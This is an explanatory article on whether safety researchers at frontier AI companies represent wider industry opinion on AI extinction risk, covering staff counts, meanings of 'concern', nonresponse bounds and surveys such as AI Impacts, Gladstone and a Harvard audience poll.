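# Do safety researchers at frontier AI companies speak for the rest of the industry?

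## Which groups are being compared, and what would it mean for one to represent another?

Frontier AI companies, also called labs, train the most capable AI models. The main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of their employees work mainly on reducing the risks of their own company's systems. These safety teams work on alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour) and interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model). Members of these teams have warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe, and some add that their colleagues think so too. Anyone who acts on such a warning needs to know whether most of the industry shares this view or only the safety teams do.

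The question reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that "the people building AI" earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that two of the company's safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him. The BBC spoke to other insiders, who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and thought the extinction talk was hypothetical and short on evidence. Some answered with "Lol". Mesazhi's Albanian-language account of those interviews, *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin*, quotes Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, who sees no real evidence that models will inevitably pursue goals that end in human deaths.

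Both accounts can be accurate, because "the people building AI" can refer to different groups. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of text, rather than on a safety team. He had done so for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Although his claim was sweeping, he wrote in the same series of posts that many at OpenAI had not deeply taken in the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them well. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reproduces the posts at length.

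### The four groups and their sizes

This question mixes together at least four groups. The first is safety teams at frontier AI companies. The second is everyone else at those companies, including the researchers who train models, engineers, salespeople and administrators. The third is the wider AI research field, meaning people who publish AI research, mostly at universities and companies that are not at the frontier. The fourth is the technology industry at large, including chipmakers, cloud providers and software firms, where most employees have never trained a model.

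It is easy to find people in all four groups who have spoken publicly, and their views differ. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who co-founded the company Adaption, told an interviewer that extinction "isn't a credible risk", according to NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance that the world ends by 2030 at zero, according to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*. Their views don't establish what the rest of their groups believe, and neither do Hubinger's.

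Nobody outside the companies has an exact count of their safety teams. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a tally posted on the forum LessWrong, lists 40 full-time technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Its compiler looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what the post's discussion calls an "intuitive guess". One reader put DeepMind's team above 40. Another noticed that the compiler had always revised past years' figures upward, and suggested that the true total might be 50% higher or even double. The compiler agreed that the figures for DeepMind and Anthropic could be too low, and that they leave out people who work on safety only part of the time.

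Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson arrived at a much bigger number. Her March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), gave a rough estimate under which everyone working on AI safety at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short digest of the column, reports her tally as about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It puts about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

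For OpenAI, one count is more than ten times the other. A few months of hiring could hardly explain that. The likelier cause is the definition of safety work. The forum tally covers teams doing technical research full time, whereas Olson's count, as Mentat points out, leaves open whether to include red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust-and-safety work and policy. Total staff also changes quickly. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a weak source, reports that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. If the number of safety staff stayed at 200, their share would fall from about 4.4% to 2.5%.

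These disagreements matter less for representation than they seem to. Even if Olson missed half of all safety staff, more than nine in ten employees of the four companies would still work on something else. But none of the counts separates the researchers who train models from the people who sell them, and "the people building AI" presumably refers to the researchers.

The forum tally also shows that most safety researchers work outside the four frontier companies it lists, which employ about 90 of the roughly 600 people it counts in technical AI safety worldwide. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has 50, more than the tally counts at any single company. A newspaper report of what "AI safety researchers believe" may therefore describe people who have never worked at a frontier company and know the mood inside one only by hearsay.

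### Four meanings of "concern"

Even with the groups sorted out, "concerned about AI" can describe quite different states of mind. The one that travels best is a probability. People in the field call it p(doom), the chance a person gives to AI causing an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Hubinger's figure was above 10% within the next decade. Definitions and time limits vary, however. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* recalls. That is not obviously the same event as the one Hubinger had in mind, and it has no date attached. (Catastrophic risk, a term that also turns up in this debate, is broader than existential risk and takes in any very large harm, such as mass deaths.)

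Worry is different from a probability estimate, and a person may hold a 10% estimate for years without losing sleep. Axios observes that inside a lab such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas the public hears it as passengers would hear it from an airline's head of safety before takeoff. The jokes that the BBC collected also show how loosely mood and estimate are connected. An outsider can learn from "Lol" that somebody is not frightened today, but little about the probability that person would write down. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and then founded an AI safety research company, attributed the jokes partly to the fact that staff had been discussing the idea for a long time, so the thought that AI would kill everyone was not new to them that week.

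People also rank risks against each other. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% can consistently sign it, since even a 1% chance of extinction is a serious risk. Hooker dismisses extinction but counts misinformation among the serious risks of AI, and she worries about who will get access to the technology. A survey that asked only whether AI concerns people would therefore group her with Hubinger.

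Finally, people can be compared by the policy they support, whether that is a pause, a slower pace, outside testing or nothing new. Amodei's case shows that this can be hard to guess from how seriously someone takes the risk. He signed the 2023 statement, and his 25% is higher than many of his critics would go, so he scores high on both ranking and probability. Anthropic nevertheless went on training frontier models. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* gives the arguments people in this position make: the benefits may be worth the gamble, nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and a less careful rival would get there first. When Amodei did call for slower development, in September 2026, he asked for stronger testing, independent evaluation and coordination between companies and governments, which is well short of a halt.

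This affects how to read the claims that insiders make about each other. Marks wrote that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. He may well be right, but "concerned" could refer to any of the four things. Reading it to mean that senior staff want to stop adds a claim Marks did not make, though he did report that many staff want to slow down.

### What it takes for one group to stand in for another

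A representative sample resembles the whole group on the matter being measured, though it may differ in other ways. A safety team could differ from the rest of its company in age, training and taste in books and still be a good sample of opinion on AI risk, provided its members' views are spread in the same way as everyone else's. Representation has to be shown separately for each question, because the same team could be a good guide to the company's views on how soon AI will be able to do most research and a bad guide to its views on whether to slow down.

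A researcher can also speak for colleagues by reporting what they say. Coxon did this when he wrote that executives and senior researchers who choose careful words for the press express fear in private. Whether such a report is representative depends much more on which colleagues talk to him than on his own opinion, and those colleagues are also a sample.

Who gets invited and who answers can both skew a survey of company staff. The sampling frame is the list from which a survey draws its respondents, and anyone missing from it cannot be included. The ideal frame is the staff directory, but only the company has that. Outsiders must use a substitute, such as a list of people who have published papers, which leaves out most engineers and everyone in sales. Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when the people who answer differ from those who were invited but did not respond. It can skew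 results in either direction. An engineer who finds the subject silly may ignore the invitation, and so may one who fears that the employer will see the answers.

A selection effect is a distortion caused by how people came to be in the group observed. If people who already think AI is dangerous are the ones who apply to safety teams, then even a well-designed survey answered by every member of those teams would not show what the rest of the company thinks, though it would describe the teams accurately.

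How much could silence hide? Take a group of any size and let *r* be the fraction heard from, and *s* the share of those people who hold a certain view. The people known to hold the view then make up *r·s* of the whole group. Nothing is known about the remaining fraction, 1 − *r*. At one extreme none of them holds the view, and the true share is *r·s*. At the other extreme all of them do, and it is *r·s* + (1 − *r*). Those two numbers are the worst-case bounds:

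*r·s* ≤ true share ≤ *r·s* + (1 − *r*)

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 100 answer a survey, and 50 of those say that AI could cause human extinction. Here *r* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.5, so the lower bound is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the upper bound is 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95. The share of all staff who would say this could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. The distance between the bounds is always 1 − *r*, so only a higher response rate can narrow it. Ten thousand answers from a company of 100,000 would leave the same gap, because the response rate is still 10%.

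The same reasoning applies to safety teams, which by Olson's tally make up 3.4% of the staff at four companies. If all 373 of those people thought extinction was a real possibility and nobody else had given a view, *r* would be 0.034 and *s* would be 1. The share among all staff could then be anywhere from 3.4% to 100%, so even unanimity in the safety teams would, by itself, tell us very little about the staff as a whole.

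In practice, researchers usually narrow the worst-case range by making assumptions about the nonrespondents, some more believable than others. The strongest assumption is that nonrespondents think exactly as respondents do, which reduces the range in the survey example to a single figure, 50%. A milder one is that the share among nonrespondents differs from the share among respondents by at most *d*, which gives a range of *s* ± (1 − *r*)·*d*. If *d* is 20 percentage points, the survey yields 32% to 68%. It is also possible to assume only which group has the larger share. If alarmed people are at least as likely to answer as everyone else, the share among nonrespondents cannot exceed the share among respondents, and the range becomes 5% to 50%. If fear of their employer makes alarmed people less likely to answer, the range becomes 50% to 95%.

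Survey researchers usually correct for uneven response rates by reweighting the answers. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 employees belong to the safety team, that all 40 answer, and that 36 of them hold the view. The other 60 answers come from the remaining 960 employees, and 14 of those 60 hold it. The raw result is still 50 out of 100. But 14 in 60 among the 960 others implies about 224 people, and adding the 36 from the safety team makes 260, or 26% of the company. (The numbers are invented, though a safety team of 4% is roughly in line with the counts.) The raw result is nearly twice as high because the safety team answered more readily. Reweighting depends on the assumption that employees outside the safety team who didn't answer think like the 60 who did, which can't be tested from the replies.

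### An audience that chose to come

A small 2026 study shows how self-selection can affect a survey figure. On 11 March, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long argued that advanced AI threatens human survival. He spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him with counterarguments for about 35, and the audience had a further 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

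Respondents took the survey anonymously on their phones. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the room, 129 completed the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards, and the analysis uses the 89 who did both.

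Before Soares spoke, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, which the study codes as 50%. Kestin and Soares compare this with a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the research group AI Impacts asked a similar question without the clause about unimpeded development. Among the 1,321 people who answered that version, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

Selection cannot explain all of a tenfold gap. Kestin and Soares list other possible causes, including the extra clause, the fixed ranges in place of free answers, and more than two years of rapid progress in AI. They add that the researchers are not a neutral benchmark either, since people who chose a career in AI may be inclined to think its problems can be solved. A cleaner comparison is on the Center for AI Safety's sentence, which several surveys have used word for word. In the hall, 93% agreed with it before the talk,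 compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. The dates still differ, and the matched group included only four undergraduates, but the wording cannot explain the differences.

Audience members who had read little about AI risk arrived with much the same estimates as those who had read a great deal, and academics did not differ significantly from everyone else. Reweighting by profession or familiarity would therefore have done little to lower the 50% figure. These people stood out because they had wanted to spend an evening on this subject, which staff directories and censuses don't record.

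Nonresponse also makes the results uncertain, even for the audience in the hall. About 57% of the 89 respondents gave a probability of 40% or more before the talk. Since about half the audience is missing from the analysis, the share for the whole room could be anywhere from roughly 28% to 79%.

After the event, the median had risen to the range of 60% to 80%, coded as 70%. The size of that rise is partly an effect of the wide ranges. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the respondents did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The changes depended on how familiar people were with the subject. Among those who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares call the evidence on experts weak,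 which is fair given that only two experts changed their answers.

They acknowledge other limits, too. People who have just heard an argument may feel some pressure to say that it moved them, and the study covered only one event with one speaker. The speaker also co-authored the study, which is a reason for caution about the persuasive effect, but hardly about the answers people gave before he began.

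The level of concern measured in the hall also depended on the question. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents wanted AI risk treated as a global priority, but only 57% put the probability at 40% or higher, so at least 36% held the first view without the second. The same audience could therefore be reported as almost unanimously alarmed or almost evenly split.

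## Has anyone surveyed the staff of frontier AI companies directly?

By October 2026 nobody had published a survey of a random sample of staff at any frontier AI company. No newspaper, union, anonymous workplace app or company appears to have published even a rough poll of these staff. The existing evidence consists of an anonymous questionnaire about whistleblowing, some sets of interviews, and a 2023 expert survey in which about half the respondents worked at the companies.

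### The whistleblowing questionnaire

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who want to report dangers at AI companies, invites any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta to take its survey. AIWI developed the questionnaire with Coventry University in England, whose ethics board approved it. The core part takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten more. The questions cover what concerns staff are aware of, how companies evaluate those concerns, which channels exist for disclosing them and what stops people from speaking up. Every question is optional, and respondents don't have to name their employer.

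Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI cannot check names against a staff list. Instead, it recruits through routes it considers verified, looks for inconsistent behaviour as people complete the questionnaire, and includes trivia that only an insider should know. It then removes answers that contradict each other. These checks would probably catch a prankster, but a former employee or a well-informed contractor could pass them. Outsiders can't judge the trivia questions, because publishing them would make them useless as a check. AIWI also promises to collect no metadata, yet describes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. The promise is presumably about IP addresses and other identifying traces, but a worried employee might not read it that way.

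AIWI won't compare or rank the companies, so it tells respondents that their answers can't help or hurt their employer. This gives staff less reason to flatter or smear their company. But readers won't learn whether staff at Anthropic and OpenAI differ, as Coxon claimed. AIWI has promised a report but doesn't seem to have published any results yet.

Even a very large response would reveal little about employees' p(doom), because none of the topics AIWI lists is a probability of catastrophe. If 1,000 people answered and 800 of them described a safety concern they had kept to themselves, the result would be useful to anyone drafting a whistleblower law. But an employee who is alarmed by weak security or by how chatbots interact with children may put the chance of extinction near zero. Respondents would also be self-selected. Olson counted more than 11,000 employees at just four companies, so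 with 1,000 answers, the worst-case bounds on the share of employees who hold a given view would be more than 90 percentage points apart.

### What interviewers heard

Interviewers can ask people to explain their answers, which isn't possible with a five-minute questionnaire, but they reach far fewer people and usually find them through contacts. The best-known interview study is one that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, then a four-person firm, for $250,000 (Krietzberg 2024, *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*). Work began in October 2022, according to VentureBeat, and Gladstone released its report in March 2024.

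Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people, including technical and leadership staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, as well as cybersecurity researchers, specialists in weapons of mass destruction and national security officials (Egan, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, CNN). Neither Egan nor Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, gives the number of company staff among them, so the total doesn't show how many insiders Gladstone heard from.

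One of those insiders told Gladstone that they thought their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another feared that their lab could not contain a human-level system, even though its leaders expected to build one soon. Many technical staff privately judged that their labs' security would not stop a sophisticated thief from stealing the models. Gladstone also asked AI experts at the labs to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%.

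Gladstone called these estimates informal and likely subject to significant bias. They are very high compared with the AI Impacts median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, which had no deadline. Gladstone's experts either had a much milder event in mind or were unusually worried, and quite possibly both. No such event happened in 2024, but that does not settle whether the estimates were too high, since an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five.

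Gladstone's interviews favoured worried people. According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Gladstone asked interviewees what risks keep them up at night, a question that people who aren't worried would have little to say about. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that the project had become "a de-facto clearing house for the concerns of frontier researchers" who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. The interviews are therefore good evidence that such researchers existed at the labs, but poor evidence of how common they were. Harris added that the people who follow the risks most closely are often the most concerned, much as Marks later argued about senior staff at Anthropic. Gladstone's interviews could not test this because they were not set up to measure knowledge separately from concern.

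A later study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), discloses much more about its methods. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed (just under 14%). The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the 25 worked at a frontier company, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

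Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI could design better AI, which would then design better AI still. Another eight came from workshops at machine-learning conferences. The remaining ten came through recommendations and contacts made in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which trains alignment researchers and also funded the study. Field and colleagues asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, but anyone found in these ways was likely to have thought about self-improving AI already, or to know someone who had.

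Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Many said it would amplify the others by speeding up every dangerous ability at once. This is a ranking of risks, without probabilities.

All the participants at frontier companies reported regular internal discussions of self-improving AI and said these were encouraged. One was impressed that leaders raised the worries themselves. Academics described a culture in which bringing up an intelligence explosion could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers were also more likely to see a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

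Several explanations fit this pattern. Company staff see unreleased models and have watched past objections fail. Some participants at the labs said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia to join them, and sceptics added that companies dependent on investors gain by exaggerating. Seven current employees are too few to show which explanation matters most. Field and colleagues list all seven only as research scientists, so readers can't tell how many worked on safety. Nobody in the study is listed as working in engineering or sales.

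The interviewers also asked whether participants' colleagues talked about the subject and whether they were worried or excited. Participants generally said their colleagues held similar views, which Field and colleagues read as a sign of broader institutional positions. It might be, if the colleagues they talk to are typical. The counts also need some caution, because the first author alone devised the themes and the team used Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort anonymised transcripts into categories for the charts.

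Other interview projects have the same recruitment problem. Field and colleagues cite two earlier studies, of eight and five researchers, which dealt mainly with bottlenecks and forecasts. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the non-profit Palisade Research filmed current and former lab staff in 2026 but found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented. The New York Times drew on a dozen employees for an article that The Straits Times ran as *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, but they were too few and too carefully chosen to count as a poll.

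### An expert survey with 25 company staff

The most systematic survey to include company staff dates from 2023. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent a survey to 92 experts and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May. Twenty-five respondents worked at "AGI labs", a term the paper uses for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) and also for Microsoft and Meta. Respondents rated 50 statements about what such labs should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

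Respondents to a survey by Schuett and colleagues agreed with nearly all the proposed practices, giving them an average rating of 1.39. Several practices, including risk assessments before release and audits of models by outsiders, each had the support of 98% of respondents. Lab staff gave the highest ratings, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. Schuett and colleagues suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more.

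That difference is less certain than it looks. The team compared the groups with a Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every value in one group with every value in the other and counts how often one is higher. With 25 lab staff and 13 academics there are only 325 pairs, so the test statistic cannot exceed 325, but the published figure is 325,295. The test must have treated each rating as a separate observation, as if one person's 50 answers came from 50 people, which makes differences look more certain than they are. The team found no significant differences between sectors on individual statements, and some averages pointed the other way. Lab staff gave an average rating of 1.4 to pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear, against 1.9 among everyone else, and 0.5 to notifying a government before deployment, against 1.5 among academics.

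The survey was not meant to represent company staff. The team picked people for their record in safety and governance, and acknowledged a likely bias towards experts they knew. It shows that 25 people who worked on these problems inside the labs wanted more precautions in the spring of 2023. They and the other experts also strongly backed the statement that a significant fraction of employees should work on safety and alignment, at 1.7. Olson's figure three years later was 3.4%, which seems low for a "significant" fraction.

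The poll closest in time is from October 2026. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, and almost four in ten wanted the most advanced systems developed more slowly, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews chose respondents by authorship, so only some of them may work at frontier companies.

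### Why staff surveys are rare

Company staff have legal reasons to be cautious about answering surveys. A researcher writing for Coventry University lists trade secrets, non-disclosure agreements, retaliation and long court cases among the things that deter them from reporting problems. The legal organisation LawAI, commenting on a proposed US whistleblower law, noted that existing law left a significant gap in protection for people who disclose a danger but can't point to a broken law. An employee could state a p(doom) without revealing trade secrets, but one who has signed strict terms may not want to risk breaching them for a survey.

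Staff also fear that their employer will identify them. AIWI describes a tool OpenAI built that used internal Slack messages and email to work out which employees had access to leaked information. AIWI relied on public reporting and did not ask the company to confirm it. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's whistleblowing channels ran through its legal team, which would have to defend the company. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, asked for anonymous ways to raise concerns, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*. Fear doesn't silence everyone, since 867 people had signed one open letter by name by late July 2026, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy in *Pacing the Frontier*. But it may well silence people in some companies more than in others,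 which would distort any comparison between them.

Only the companies have full staff directories, and they have little reason to publish a survey of their employees. They may already ask staff about risk in private surveys. If half the staff of a company thought its product might cause a catastrophe, publishing that result would interest regulators and plaintiffs, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. If hardly anyone thought so, the result would embarrass executives who have warned of catastrophe. It is therefore safer for a company not to publish, unless a rival or a government makes silence look worse.

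### A survey that would work

A company would give its staff directory, including teams and job types, to an outside body such as a university survey centre. That body would choose whom to invite and would never tell the company who they were. Each person invited would get a single-use link. Only people in the directory could answer, which would solve AIWI's verification problem without trivia.

If a company had 4,500 people (about the size reported for OpenAI in March 2026), with 200 in safety teams, the outside body could invite all 200, to describe that small group well, and a random 600 of the other 4,300. If 70% of the 600 replied, there would be 420 answers. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* estimated from *n* answers is 1.96·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 4.8 percentage points here when *p* is 0.5. The 30% who didn't reply would matter far more, because their missing answers alone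 would leave worst-case bounds 30 points apart.

Money is better spent on reminders, and on paid time to answer, than on more invitations. If the surveyors emailed all 4,300 people and 15% replied, they would get 645 answers and a smaller margin of error, but the worst-case bounds would be 85 points apart because the views of the other 85% would be unknown. They could also try hard to reach a random sample of non-respondents by phone, to see whether they think differently. A 70% response rate would be ambitious, since Schuett and colleagues got 55% from experts they had chosen partly for their willingness to take part.

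Reporting results by team would show whether safety researchers speak for everyone else, but it also makes anonymity hardest to protect. The outside body could keep names and answers in separate systems, as Schuett and colleagues did, and publish nothing about groups with fewer than, say, ten respondents. It would also have to prevent readers from subtracting one published group from another to isolate a small team. Even in a group of 15, nobody's answer is private if all 15 give the same one, so the surveyors might publish broad ranges for small teams. They would have to pool xAI's answers with those of other companies, since xAI has two or three safety staff by Olson's tally.

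The company should agree in advance that the outside body will publish the results, whatever they are. Otherwise only reassuring surveys will appear. Several companies could take part together so that none has to go first.

The questions should distinguish the four meanings of concern and give a fixed definition and time limit for any probability. Reusing the wording of the Center for AI Safety's sentence and of the AI Impacts question would allow direct comparison with the public and with other researchers. The surveyors could easily also ask respondents what share of their colleagues outside their own team they think would agree with them. Coxon, Marks and several of the people Field and colleagues interviewed have made claims about what their colleagues think. The surveyors could compare each team's guesses with the answers from colleagues outside it.

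## What do surveys of the wider AI research field show?

Several teams have surveyed people who publish AI research, and thousands have answered. Their responses show whether a safety researcher's warning is unusual in the wider field, but they are only indirect evidence of what that researcher's colleagues think.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has given AI researchers nearly the same questionnaire four times. Kestin and Soares compared its 2023 results with those from their Harvard audience. The group collected the latest answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The group's website describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, since its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

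For the latest wave, the team emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that 2,052 people replied, a response rate of 10%. The team then removed nearly a quarter of these replies because they came from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. If the same share of those who didn't reply had also been invited by mistake, about 15,000 invitations went to eligible researchers, and their response rate was still about 10%.

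The central question, which Kestin and Soares used for comparison, is about the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A second version specifies human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and a third adds a limit of 100 years. Each respondent gets one version at random. On the general version, the median answer in 2024 was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

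Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is close to the middle of these researchers' answers, but his estimate covers only the next ten years, while AI Impacts' general question has no deadline. A researcher who expects the danger to arise in the 2070s could answer 10% to that question and still put the chance for the next ten years near zero.

In the first wave, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), respondents divided 100% of the probability among five possible long-run effects of highly advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median for that worst outcome was 5%. Later waves kept this question and added the ones on extinction or disempowerment. The table also gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task.

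| Answers collected | Respondents | Venues | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment | 50% chance of machines better at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 5% ("extremely bad" outcome) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 10% | 2042 |

The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, which makes the change look bigger than it was. A median reaches 10% once half the respondents answer 10% or more. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% gave such an answer, depending on the version of the question, according to IFLScience. The combined share for 2023 must lie in that range, so the rise to 51% in 2024 was at most ten percentage points. The mean on the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

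Individual answers differ much more than the survey waves do. In 2023 they ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace (2023) lined up every answer to the five-outcome question from 2022. The change since 2016 that struck her most was a new group of people who thought the worst outcome very likely.

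Many researchers who saw a substantial chance of disaster were still optimists. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from machines that outperform people at everything were more likely than bad ones. Of those optimists, 48% still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Of the pessimists, 59% put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 5% or more.

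Respondents also disagreed about policy, despite their high estimates. When asked in December 2024 which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace had grown from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed more on research priorities, with 72% wanting more or much more work on AI safety.

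### The nine in ten who didn't answer

With a response rate of 10%, the worst-case bounds on the 51% who gave at least a 10% chance run from 5% to 95%.

In the discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 wave, alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated how much the result would change if researchers worried about the risk were more likely to answer. If they were three times as likely to answer as the others, an observed 40% share of worried researchers would correspond to a true share of about 20%. He thought an effect of that size was implausible because the invitation presented the survey as being about progress in AI.

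His reasoning works for any response advantage. Let *k* be how many times likelier the worried are to answer, and *s* their share among the respondents. Their share *p* of everyone invited is then

*p* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

If worried researchers were twice as likely as others to answer, the 2024 result of 51% would imply a true share of 34%. If they were three times as likely, the true share would be 26%, and if they were only half as likely, it would be 68%. For the true share to be as low as 10%, worried researchers would have to have been more than nine times as likely to answer. About half of them would then have answered, compared with about one in twenty of the rest.

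In October 2025, Grace explained in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mostly covers the 2023 wave, why she thinks the bias is small. The team wrote to every author it could reach, paid $50 for a completed survey and sent many reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished, so hardly anyone quit partway through because they disliked the questions.

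About 15% of those who looked at the questions answered none of them. If the proportion was the same in 2024 and everyone who left without answering would have given less than 10%, the 51% would fall to about 43%.

Grace's best evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the 2023 median comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, the answer one would expect from somebody in the AI safety community. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median was 5%, the same as for everyone. This check can't account for people who never opened the email, and there were more of them in 2024 than in 2023, when the response rate was 15%.

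Grace also found that women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average invitee. They tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall risk estimate slightly.

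Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he thought many of them came from a "doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also turned the survey down, because she doesn't answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that junior people, who have fewer emails to deal with, were more likely to take part.

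If she is right, the estimates may be too high. In the 2022 wave, researchers with five years' experience or less saw greater risks than their seniors did, the reverse of what Marks reported from Anthropic. Both patterns could be real, since seniority at a company that talks constantly about AI risk is different from seniority in a university department.

### Frontier companies are mostly missing

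According to Portfolio, Grace's team thinks researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample because these companies have published less and less at the venues from which the team drew its list. Someone who spent 2023 training a model at OpenAI and published nothing could not be invited, so reminders and a $50 payment could not correct this gap. The sample may include a few company staff who published while at a university in 2023 and moved to a lab by the following December.

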